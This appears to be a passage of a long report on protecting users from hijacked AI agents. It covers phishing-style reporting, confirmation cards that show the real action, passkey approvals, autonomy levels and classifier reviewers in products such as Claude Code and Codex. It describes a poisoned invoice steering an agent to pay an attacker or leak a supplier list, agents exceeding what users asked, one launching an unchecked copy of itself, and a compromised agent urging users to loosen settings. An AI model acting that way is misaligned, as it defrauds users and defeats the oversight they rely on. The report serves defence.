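The software could give more weight to reports from people with a good record, but most people have hardly any record. In the company experiment, 90 per cent of the employees who reported anything reported six emails or fewer. Twenty-two per cent of reporters were wrong every time, but most of these had made only one report.

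Attackers can also abuse the button. Three fake accounts could be enough to lock a competitor's website or a document that a company needs that day. To make this harder, the software can accept only one report per verified account and check the logs to see whether the reporter's agent used the source. An attacker could still get several agents to read the document before reporting it, so a person should review any lock that affects many users, and the lock should expire if nobody confirms it. Inside a company, false reports are riskier for the attacker because each account belongs to a known employee. Sun and colleagues mention fake phishing reports as a possible problem but didn't study them.

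### Why people don't report, and why they need an answer

Sun and colleagues asked 89 people what they would do about an imagined phishing attack. Fifteen said they wouldn't report it. The most common reason was the effort, such as finding out where to send the report, followed by doubts that reporting would achieve anything. A button can remove most of the effort but not the doubts. Among participants who wouldn't report an attack to the impersonated company, 53 per cent gave reasons to do with the outcome, most often that the company could do nothing.

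Embarrassment may matter more when an agent is involved, because the log shows that the user approved the payment. There is little direct evidence of this. In the company experiment, only 6 per cent of people who fell for a simulated email, for instance by entering their password, reported it immediately. Some of the others may have been ashamed, but many probably didn't realise what had happened. Employers can make mistakes easier to admit by promising not to punish people who report them. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, also recommends telling employees how the organisation handles reports, and notes that people with little job experience are less likely to report phishing.

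Reporters also need an answer for practical reasons. Someone who has paused a payment has to know whether it can go ahead. At the bank, clicking the button moves the email to the deleted items, so an employee who has reported a genuine request must retrieve it before dealing with it. A slow answer delays ordinary work and gives people a reason not to report the next suspicious message.

Lain and colleagues found that employees who received confirmation of a correct report sent more reports than those who didn't. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the feedback. The researchers randomly chose who could receive feedback, but then moved people who had only reported legitimate emails into the group without it. Someone who reports often is more likely to be right at least once, so this tended to leave the more active reporters in the group with feedback.

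When a user mistakenly reports an attack, the wording of the reply matters. "This was not an attack" may sound like a reprimand, and Doing and colleagues suggest telling people that it is still right to report messages with suspicious features.

### Where reports about agents go in 2026

Reporting an agent often takes more than one click. According to OpenAI's instructions, a ChatGPT user taps the thumbs-down symbol under a message, selects an issue, chooses "Safety or Legal concern" and follows the prompts. Users can also report GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI may review reported websites and apply filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on untrustworthy ones, which could protect other users from a poisoned page.

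Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* covers an extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser. It advises users to stop the task immediately if Claude suddenly visits unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information, then report the problem through the chat's feedback options. Because these are separate steps, a user who only sends feedback may leave the agent running. Employers can restrict which sites Claude may use or switch the extension off, but the feedback goes to Anthropic, so an employer would need its own channel to hear about the problem.

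Google requires Play store apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Users might not find an agent's polite request for a password offensive, so the requests that matter most for this defence could go unreported if the button is labelled with that word.

Microsoft Teams has a better route for companies, although it deals with suspicious people, not agents. Users can report someone from outside the company to their employer's administrators. Microsoft (2026) announced a similar function for meetings, planned for late 2026, which also gives administrators details of the meeting. An employer that received reports about agents this way could freeze a payment or warn other employees within minutes. The vendor can remove a malicious agent or improve a filter for all its customers, so a serious report should ideally reach both the employer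 and the vendor.

Regulators and public databases are too slow to stop an attack in progress. Sun and colleagues found that US government channels for reporting phishing don't act on individual cases. The Agent Incident Registry lists only events that are already public. It can help researchers find patterns, but a user who has just sent money to the wrong account should contact the bank and the employer first.

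OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, that it uses both software and people to review content, and that it tells reporters about any enforcement action "as appropriate". It may also act against people who submit plainly unfounded reports. Neither this document nor Anthropic's guidance gives figures for the number of reports, the time taken to answer them or the share that lead to action.

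### Do companies act on reports?

Sun and colleagues tested what reporting phishing achieves by building harmless imitations of company websites and reporting 646 of them. They sent 518 reports to the imitated companies by email and 28 through online forms, and forwarded 100 text messages to 7726, a US number for reporting spam. Nobody visited 28.5 per cent of the reported sites. Google Safe Browsing, a list that major browsers use to block dangerous sites, blocked 73 per cent of the sites reported to 7726, 3.3 per cent of those reported by email and none of those reported through forms.

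Some companies may have acted in other ways. Hosting firms and others contacted the researchers about 12 of the sites, and the researchers had arranged for the sites to stay online. But the large gap between the channels suggests that how companies handle a report matters at least as much as how easy it is to send. About half of the companies that received emails replied, mostly with automatic messages, and none said it had blocked or taken down a site.

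These companies had a good reason to act, since the sites imitated their own brands. An agent's vendor may have a weaker reason, because a report is a complaint about its own product and suspending a popular agent would annoy many customers. The vendor may also bear little of the loss. Anthropic, for example, tells users of its browser extension that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases. But reports also give a vendor examples of real attacks that it can use to improve its defences, and a widely publicised fraud could hurt it more than a brief suspension.

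An employer whose own money is at risk has a stronger incentive to investigate. It can also pressure the vendor by asking for a maximum response time in the contract and regular figures on how many reports the vendor received, how many it confirmed and how long it took to protect other customers.

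## What must a confirmation show for an approval to mean anything?

A reporting button relies on the user to report a problem, whereas a confirmation pauses the agent until the user answers. An approval is meaningful only if the user reads the confirmation, it describes the action that will really run, and the user can tell a right payee or amount from a wrong one. Recent designs can make the description accurate, at least for web forms and payments, but they can't ensure that users read it or know which bank account a supplier really uses.

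### What a 93 per cent approval rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. In its later announcement, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. It took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but added that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

An approval rate can't separate careful users from careless ones. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A careful user refuses it, along with six harmless requests that weren't what they wanted. A careless user refuses seven harmless requests and approves the harmful one. Both have an approval rate of 93 per cent. And if every request were harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

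People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. But someone who switches prompts off may have read every one until then, so these figures don't measure how well people judge the prompts they see.

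### How carefully people read prompts

To measure whether users catch requests they ought to refuse, researchers have to plant such requests. In one test of this kind, Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

People did better in an experiment that described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and some follow-up work. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94 per cent of the necessary ones and 40 per cent of the seven that went beyond the request.

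Many of them must therefore have been reading. The 40 per cent also overstates their carelessness, because 30 of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the rate falls to 32 per cent. Nobody's own money was at stake, though, and an attacker would probably find a better pretext than an unrequested lounge pass.

Another 44 people saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight of the necessary actions for them. They approved 46 per cent of the seven unrequested actions. The difference from 40 per cent could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. Eighteen decisions, which took a little over two minutes in all, may be too few to tire anyone.

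Habituation, the weakening of a response to something people see again and again, builds up over days. The clearest experiments concern security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered at least partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed permission warnings when they installed phone apps. The decline was smaller when the appearance of the warnings kept changing. An agent's confirmations could also vary in appearance, but this would make genuine ones harder to recognise, because users rely partly on their familiar look.

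People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) covered more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings. Most people rarely see such warnings, whereas a busy agent may ask for approval all day.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a similar drift among software practitioners using agents, who say they click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip the review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A company that gives an agent more freedom because its user always approves could be relying on someone who no longer reads the prompts.

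### Showing the real action

When the agent writes the text of a confirmation, that text can misrepresent the action the user is approving. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe a remedy for agents that operate a web browser. It works in five steps:

1. Just before the agent submits a form or does anything else that may be irreversible, ordinary code reads the details from the form itself. These include the recipient, the amount, any file to upload and the site that will receive the data. The code doesn't rely on the model's summary or the label on the button.
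2. The browser shows these details on a card in its own frame, outside the web page. The page can't alter the card, and the model writes none of it.
3. The code looks for the recipient and the amount in the instruction that the user typed. If either is missing, the card marks the action as high-risk. It does the same if the user only asked for information, such as a summary of some reviews, and the agent tries to submit something.
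4. "Deny" is the most prominent button, and nothing happens unless the user approves. An action whose details all match the instruction needs only a single tap.
5. As the request leaves the browser, the code compares its recipient and amount with the ones the user approved. If either has changed, the browser stops the request and shows a new card.

Even when nobody is attacking, an action's effect can change after the user approves it and before it runs. Zhang (2026), in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, calls such an approval "stale consent". For example, if a user approves an email to a mailing list and someone adds 50 people to the list a minute later, the same request will send the email to those 50 people too. Zhang proposes rehearsing a risky action first, so that the user approves its effect and not just the request.

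Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios, 13 with an attack and 11 with an ordinary task. Attacks succeeded in 68 to 100 per cent of trials without confirmation, depending on the model, and in none with the card. With an ordinary confirmation that used text from the page, 72 per cent of attacks succeeded, barely fewer than the 78 per cent across all models with no confirmation. Agents completed 78 per cent of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80 per cent without it, and the card never led to a legitimate task being refused.

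A program played the user in all these trials, and in those with the card it refused every action marked as high-risk. The result therefore shows that the card marked the attacks or that the final check caught them. It doesn't show that a person would have refused, because tired people sometimes approve things marked as risky.

The test was also small, with 293 trials across four set-ups, which suggests about 40 attacks against the complete card. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for false alarms, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 7 or 8 per cent, even against a user who checked as thoroughly as the program.

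The absence of false refusals depends on the choice of tasks. Whenever a legitimate task involved an outside recipient or an amount, the user's instruction supplied it. Real instructions are often vaguer. Someone who writes "pay the electricity bill" gives neither the account nor the amount, so the card would mark an honest payment as high-risk. After a few months of such false alarms, the mark would be of little use as a warning. The card also appeared 0.94 times per legitimate task, so it doesn't spare users many prompts.

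*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested the same idea with 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30 per cent of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 per cent when they saw a card built from the real action. With the card they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text. Without those cases, the share would be about 2 per cent. These figures can't predict how well people would do as approvers, but they are directly relevant to products such as Claude Code, where a model approves actions in the user's place.

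### Why commands are harder to explain than payments

The card is based on the principle of consent integrity. The term comes from *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026), which applied it to coding agents three months earlier. Weng sets four conditions. Software outside the agent's control must describe the real action. The description must include the facts that matter for security, such as whether the action destroys files or sends data to another computer. The agent must not be able to alter the display or answer for the user. And no other action may run under the same approval.

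A browser card can show what the user is approving more easily, because a payment form usually has separate fields for the payee and the amount. A shell command may reveal almost nothing about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains.

Weng's prototype reads such scripts where it can and marks a command as uninspectable if it can't determine what the command does. When Weng tested it on 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs, it identified a specific danger in 30 per cent, marked 60 per cent as uninspectable and let 10 per cent through without a prompt. It also marked 87 per cent of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable. Because the mark was more common on normal commands than on harmful ones, a user would have no reason to treat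 it as a warning.

The prototype could ask less often if it trusted more programs, but every misuse that got through without a prompt used a program it already trusted. Weng concludes that a checker of this kind can avoid missed attacks or needless prompts, but not both. An earlier version missed nothing in Weng's own test set but still let common misuses of trusted programs through. Irshad and colleagues also wrote their own scenarios, so there is good reason to be cautious about their zero.

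Weng's prototype analyses commands and ties each approval to one action, but it assumes a display that the agent can't reach. Irshad and colleagues built such a display and tested it with working agents.

### How much a card should show

An accurate confirmation can still leave out the detail that matters. Course slides from UT Austin recommend showing the targets, the values, the timing, the exact content and the conditions that must hold. Their example is an agent that publishes a make-up quiz for one student. The approval names the student, the quiz and the opening and closing times, and requires that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. If the button said only "Publish quiz?", a teacher could not tell if the quiz was about to go to the whole class instead.

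Some of the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues support showing everything that could do harm. In these experiments, a simulated person read the main fields but sometimes overlooked a difference. When the confirmation card showed only the payee and the amount, 20 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 6 per cent for the full card. The short card hid changes such as an extra recipient on an email. The researchers chose how often the simulated person would overlook each kind of difference, so the direction of the result is more meaningful than its size.

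More detail also gives users more to read, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing information when there was too much of it or they were tired. A confirmation card can reduce the effort by putting the recipient and the amount at the top and marking what has changed since last time. It can also show whether the user can undo the action, which helps them judge how carefully to decide.

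The confirmation card probably shouldn't show the agent's own explanation, or should at least hide it at first. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who believes the agent's text whenever it is visible. When the agent misdescribed its actions, 54 per cent of attacks on this user succeeded, whether or not the card also showed the accurate details. Removing the explanation cut that to 5 per cent. The 15 language models did equally well with and without it. Nobody knows whether real users behave more like the simulated user or the language models.

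Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives a reason to worry about approvals based on trust. People usually hedge or say "I don't know" when they are out of their depth, whereas AI systems sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds for a claim. An AI's explanation therefore can't replace evidence the user can inspect. This supports ASI09's advice to leave out the model's own rationales.

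Some harms result from several actions that each look reasonable alone. Suppose a user tells an agent never to share the customer list outside the company. The agent later asks to copy the list to a project folder, then to give an outside contractor access to that folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a confirmation that restates what the user asked for and shows what the pending action would do in combination with earlier ones. The second confirmation would then show that the contractor is about to receive the customer list. The software would have to track where data has gone, which is much harder than reading a payment form.

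### Passkeys, phones and second approvers

A "yes" typed in the agent's own chat is weak proof of the user's approval, because a compromised agent may be able to supply the answer itself. European rules for remote payments offer a better model. The code that authorises a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. A code that only proves the user's identity isn't tied to those details.

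Kodathala and colleagues used a passkey to build a similar system for agents. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the user's device and signs messages after the user unlocks it, for instance with a fingerprint. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, a separate computer writes a standard description of the action and calculates a short code from it. The user's phone shows a card based on the description, and if the user approves, the passkey signs a message that depends on the code. The separate computer then carries out the action in its stored description, so the agent can't substitute another one. Each approval works only once.

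The signature also leaves a record that an outsider can check later. None of the ten agent frameworks and protocols that Kodathala and colleagues examined produces one. In four of the eight cases they could test, the action that ran could differ from the one the user had approved.

The passkey only proves that the user's device signed a particular request. The part of the phone that signs the request doesn't display it, so the user has to trust the page that shows the card. The signature also doesn't prove that the user read or understood the card. If a company treats the record as proof of informed consent, it could end up blaming an employee who was deceived.

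The second device made no measurable difference to security in these experiments. An equally accurate card on the agent's own computer gave the same result as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version let users approve similar actions in advance. The close match makes sense because none of the simulated attackers could alter the computer's display. A phone is worth the extra effort if an attacker might control the computer, or if someone will later need proof of the approval.

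A second channel can also provide new information. If an employee taps "approve" on a payment request sent to their phone, the phone protects the approval, but the employee learns nothing new about the payee. A call to the supplier, on a number that didn't come from the agent or the invoice, could reveal that the account is wrong.

Requiring a second person's approval adds another chance to notice a problem. If two people each approve a dangerous request 86 per cent of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, both will approve it about 75 per cent of the time. If each approves 40 per cent of the time, the rate for unrequested actions in Yan's experiment, both will approve 16 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the two decide independently, which is optimistic. People who see the same card tend to miss the same things, and each may relax because the other is checking.

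A second approver is more useful if they check something different from the first. One person can confirm that the company owes the money while the other compares the account with the supplier file, so an attacker has to get past two different checks. A second approval delays the action and takes up a colleague's time, so a company would probably reserve it for large payments and other actions that can't be reversed. Two approvers who each handle 80 requests a day will tire just as one does, unless something limits the number of requests.

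### An accurate card for the wrong account

Suppose the agent in the invoice fraud makes the payment itself, after asking the employee to confirm it. A perfect card accurately shows the amount, the supplier's name as it appears in the payment form, and the attacker's account number. Kodathala and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their guarantees, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the card shows truthfully.

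Tracing the account number to the user's instruction is of limited help. If the employee wrote "pay this month's invoice", the number isn't in the instruction, so the Verifiable Action Card would mark the payment as high-risk. It would do the same for almost every honest invoice, since people rarely type account numbers into such instructions. If the employee had instead asked the agent for the number and then pasted it into a request to pay, the card would treat it as the employee's own choice. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their card can't help a user who has been tricked into requesting the harmful action.

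The employee needs a record that neither the attacker nor the agent could have changed.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Effect on the invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate card | Shows the payment that will really happen | Displays the attacker's account number |
| Check at execution | Stops a payment that differs from the approved one | None, because the two are the same |
| Passkey on a phone | Stops the agent from approving in the user's place | Proves that the employee approved the wrong account |
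| Second person with the same card | A second chance to become suspicious | Small, because the number looks plausible to both |
| Supplier file that the agent can't edit | An account number to compare with | Reveals the mismatch |
| Call to the supplier on a known number | Confirmation from the real payee | Reveals the fraud, even if the supplier file is out of date |

The card should show whether the account number matches the one in the supplier file, because people are bad at spotting a changed digit in a long number. It could read: "This is not the account in the supplier file. You have paid the other account eleven times." The user's bank may also check the payee's name against the name on the account.

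Mismatches should be far rarer than payments, so asking for a phone call about each mismatch is realistic. For a first payment to a new supplier, the file has no earlier account to compare with, so the call is the only one of these checks that can show whether the account number is right.

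## How do adjustable autonomy levels work?

An autonomy level sets in advance which of an agent's actions require the user's confirmation. In the example below, a sensible level cuts confirmation prompts in a working day from 50 to ten while still requiring one for every payment and outgoing message.

### From ten levels to five roles

Engineers defined levels of automation long before there were AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels for machines such as remote-controlled submersibles. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the fifth, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at the tenth it makes every decision itself.

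A single scale cannot show when a machine does one part of a job alone and leaves another to a person. For this reason, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, rated four parts separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the original invoice fraud, the assistant gathers and analyses the information alone, but the employee makes the payment, so the assistant would rate high on the first two parts and low on the last.

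*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and answers its questions about preferences. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for something important. An observer can only watch the agent and stop it.

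These roles help a designer decide what kind of product to build, but they don't determine whether the software should hold back a particular email. Two agents could both treat the user as an approver, even if one asks before every payment and the other only when a login fails. A developer could write the role into the model's instructions, but a compromised agent may ignore them. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions influence what the model tries to do, while permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

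### A level as a table of permissions

To enforce a level, the developer sorts the agent's possible actions into classes and marks each class "allow", "ask" or "forbid" in a table. Ordinary code checks every tool call against this table before running it. If a call fits no class, the code should ask or refuse.

Suppose an office assistant takes 200 actions in a day. It reads 150 files and messages, makes 40 edits that the user could easily undo, sends eight messages and makes two payments. The columns below show four possible autonomy levels.

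| Class of action | Actions per day | Read-only | Cautious | Standard | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 150 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Reversible edits | 40 | Forbid | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Outgoing messages | 8 | Forbid | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| Payments | 2 | Forbid | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Changing its own level | 0 | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Prompts per day | | 0 | 50 | 10 | 2 |

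The number of prompts is the sum of the actions in every class marked "ask", so Cautious gives 40 + 8 + 2 = 50 a day. Moving from Cautious to Standard removes 40 of these prompts, and the user risks only edits that they can reverse. Moving from Standard to Relaxed removes just eight more, but a compromised agent could then email the customer list to a stranger without a prompt. That looks like a poor tradeoff for most offices. It might be a better one for an agent that answers 200 customers a day, and the developer could then put replies to existing customers in a class of their own.

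Several people may write rules for the same agent, so the software also needs a way to settle conflicts. Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, so a narrow permission can't override a broad prohibition. The network rules in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also put denials first. A company can use this order to limit how much autonomy its employees can give an agent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company limits its own employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, to two settings, one that only allows reading and one that allows writing in an approved workspace. Employees can choose either setting but can't give Codex more access.

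### Actions that are hard to classify

Shell commands are much harder to classify correctly than a dedicated payment tool, because an agent can write the same command in many ways. For example, a Claude Code rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't catch a version with an extra option between the two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary. For firm limits, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the agent words it.

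Agents that work by clicking on a screen are harder still to control. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a click may land on a program's own toolbar or on a button that an attacker controls. Their system therefore classifies clicks by their place on the screen and blocks those in areas that outsiders can influence. On one test set, it completed 86.2 per cent of tasks with no successful attack, while an earlier design with similar aims completed 18.5 per cent.

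Even reading can do harm, because the agent opens a web page by sending a request to the site, and an injected instruction could make it put a secret in the page's address. The developer should therefore separate reading local files from opening web pages.

Permissions that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports a proposal that no agent should have all three of these: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The Relaxed level fails this test because the assistant can read the company's files, read a stranger's invoice and send email without asking. The Standard level passes only as long as the user pays attention to the eight prompts about messages.

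### What the invoice attack meets at each level

The poisoned invoice could make the agent do several things, and the levels treat them differently.

| What the hijacked agent tries to do | Read-only | Cautious | Standard | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the employee the attacker's account number | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Put that number in the supplier file | Blocked | Prompt | Succeeds | Succeeds |
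| Email the supplier list to the attacker | Blocked | Prompt | Prompt | Succeeds |
| Pay the attacker | Blocked | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |

No autonomy level affects the original fraud, shown in the first row. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for ChatGPT's most restrictive setting, likewise acknowledges that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer with the setting on.

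The second row shows that a reversible action can still do harm. Anyone could change the number in the supplier file back, but if nobody notices the change, the next confirmation will compare the attacker's account with the altered file and report a match. A file that another safeguard relies on needs its own class, which the agent may read but never edit.

With a trustworthy file, the developer could also have the software ask about payments to accounts in the file and forbid all others until someone has confirmed the new account. Seip and colleagues' system uses a similar principle. A value from an untrusted part of the screen can trigger an important action only if it matches an expectation drawn from trusted sources, and the component that forms the expectation never sees the value. An attacker can make this check fail, which delays an honest payment, but can't make it accept an account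 of their choice.

The fourth row looks the same at three levels, but the fraudulent payment is one of about 50 prompts under Cautious and one of about three under Relaxed. If repeated prompts make people less careful, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests, Cautious could be the worst of the three at stopping that payment.

### What products offered in late 2026

Coding agents have the most detailed settings. The table's entries for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Permission modes*, and those for Codex come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The entries for Copilot in the Edge browser come from Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025), which describes a preview version.

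| Product and setting | What the agent does without asking the user | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reads project files and runs read-only commands | The user approves most of it |
| Claude Code, Accept edits | Also edits files in the project | The user approves most of it |
| Claude Code, Auto (the usual default) | Reads and edits files in the project | A classifier approves or blocks most of it |
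| Claude Code, Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still bring up a prompt or a refusal |
| Codex, Default | Works inside a sandbox | The user approves |
| Codex, Auto-review | Works inside the same sandbox | A second agent approves or denies |
| Codex, Full Access | Everything | Nothing remains to approve |
| Edge, Balanced (default) | Visits sites on Microsoft's list | The user approves other sites |
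| Edge, Strict | Visits no site | The user approves every site |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | Reads stored copies of web pages and files the user uploads | Live browsing, agent mode and file downloads are off |

Claude Code also has a mode called "don't ask", which blocks every action that would otherwise need approval. It suits an agent that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer prompts. A level like this can remove prompts without giving the agent more freedom, but some tasks may go unfinished.

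Browsing agents also have limits that apply only on certain sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on some sites. In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the agent paused on sensitive sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching. But the results from HAT-Lab showed that users can watch an agent and still fail to notice problems.

OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* also describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent couldn't use the user's existing logins without specific approval. A hijacked agent could still visit a bank's website, but not as the customer. This limit is strong because it holds even if the user isn't watching, but it makes the mode useless for any task that needs the account. OpenAI shut Atlas down in August 2026 and moved its functions to a Chrome extension. According to International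 Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, the extension can act on sites where the user is already signed in, given the right permissions.

Lockdown Mode is meant for people who would lose more in an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), published when the mode launched in February 2026, gave executives and security teams as examples and said most users didn't need it. OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. The mode turns off features that could carry data to an attacker rather than trying to recognise attacks, so its main protection doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It still has gaps, because Codex keeps its network access and companies can leave some connected apps switched on.

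### When a classifier gives the approval

Both coding agents let a model take over most approvals, which adds a fourth entry, "review", to the table of permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes only who approves. The agent keeps the same sandbox and limits on files and network access.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. It asked to take the other 720 outside, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

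| Published result | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Actions missed in which the agent overstepped | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 0.7% of artificial injections in three categories |

The table doesn't show that Codex has the better reviewer. Codex's cases of overstepping were artificial, whereas Anthropic's came from real sessions and may be harder to recognise. When OpenAI included other kinds of injection, such as those that delete or tamper with data, Auto-review's miss rate rose to 9.8 per cent, although OpenAI considered most of these misses minor. Auto-review may also have been right to deny some of the ordinary requests that it denied.

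The published rates are also for an older system. Anthropic measured them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default, which may well have improved the results.

If a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent reviewed the office assistant's 40 edits and eight messages, it would wrongly block about one action every five days. The user would still decide on the two payments. That would be very little work for the user, but nobody has shown that rates measured on programming apply to office work. The missing evidence has mattered more since late October 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Many users of these apps don't write code, and the published safety tests cover only Claude Code.

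Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents a classifier as equal to a careful person. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really checks every action, and advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Auto-review doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox. Codex has an advantage over Claude Code in that it stops the run after repeated denials instead of asking the user to decide.

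### Who may change the level, and for how long

The agent must not be able to raise its own autonomy level, because a compromised agent could then remove every other limit. Claude Code guards its settings files, and no saved permission can approve a change to them in advance. It also ignores a project's own settings file if the file would turn on auto mode or bypass mode. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a project that switched off the checks for anyone who downloaded it. However, in bypass mode, which gives the agent the most freedom, it can normally edit the guarded files without asking.

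An agent can also get around its autonomy level by starting another agent with a higher level. Trębacz and colleagues found a user whose settings always allowed Codex to launch a copy of itself with the checks switched off. Claude Code's classifier blocks such launches by default. It also reviews the helper agents that Claude Code starts, whatever level their own settings specify.

For the same reason, the agent shouldn't urge the user to raise the level. A compromised agent could write "I can't open this invoice in Lockdown Mode", and on a personal account the user can turn the mode off for that chat with two clicks. Software can't reliably stop a model from writing such a sentence, but it can keep the control outside the agent's reach and warn the user that an unexpected request to loosen the settings is a sign of an attack. In a company, an administrator can assign an employee a Lockdown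 Mode role. No other role can then restore the blocked features, so the employee can't turn the mode off.

The product's design may also encourage users to give the agent more autonomy. Some of Claude Code's prompts offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" next to the ordinary "Yes", so users see the suggestion just when they are tired of prompts. Switching may even be safer here, given how poorly the paid testers did, but the same button would be a bad idea if it led to a mode with no checks. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco proposes an "autonomy dial" with four positions, from "Observe & Suggest" to "Act Autonomously". One of his measures of success is the share of users who move to the highest position within a week of undoing an action. A team that adopted this as a target would have a reason to push users towards that position.

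Some actions should need approval at every level, because someone who picks a relaxed level for managing their calendar probably isn't thinking about bank transfers. For an office agent, these would include payments to new payees and permanent deletions. Claude Code applies this rule to commands that would delete the user's home folder or other critical locations. In auto and bypass modes, it refuses the command if nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes. This reverses Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level, where the system acts unless the user objects in time, and is the better choice for an agent that may be running while its user is away.

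In bypass mode, users can turn off even the prompt for these deletions, using a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously". Claude Code reads this setting only from the environment in which the user starts the program, so the agent can't turn it on by editing a settings file.

Permissions should expire, since people forget what they have allowed. If a user grants two standing permissions a week and never removes any, the agent will have 104 after a year, and an attacker needs only one that allows the attack. If each permission expired after 30 days, the agent would have about nine at a time. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter version, in which the agent receives each permission for one task and loses it as soon as the task ends, but notes that this is awkward for recurring work such as a daily calendar update.

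Claude Code's expiry rules seem backwards. Permission to edit files ends with the session, but if the user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, the permission applies to all future sessions in that project, even though commands can usually do more damage than edits. However, a saved rule covers only the commands named in the prompt, and the user can remove it at any time.

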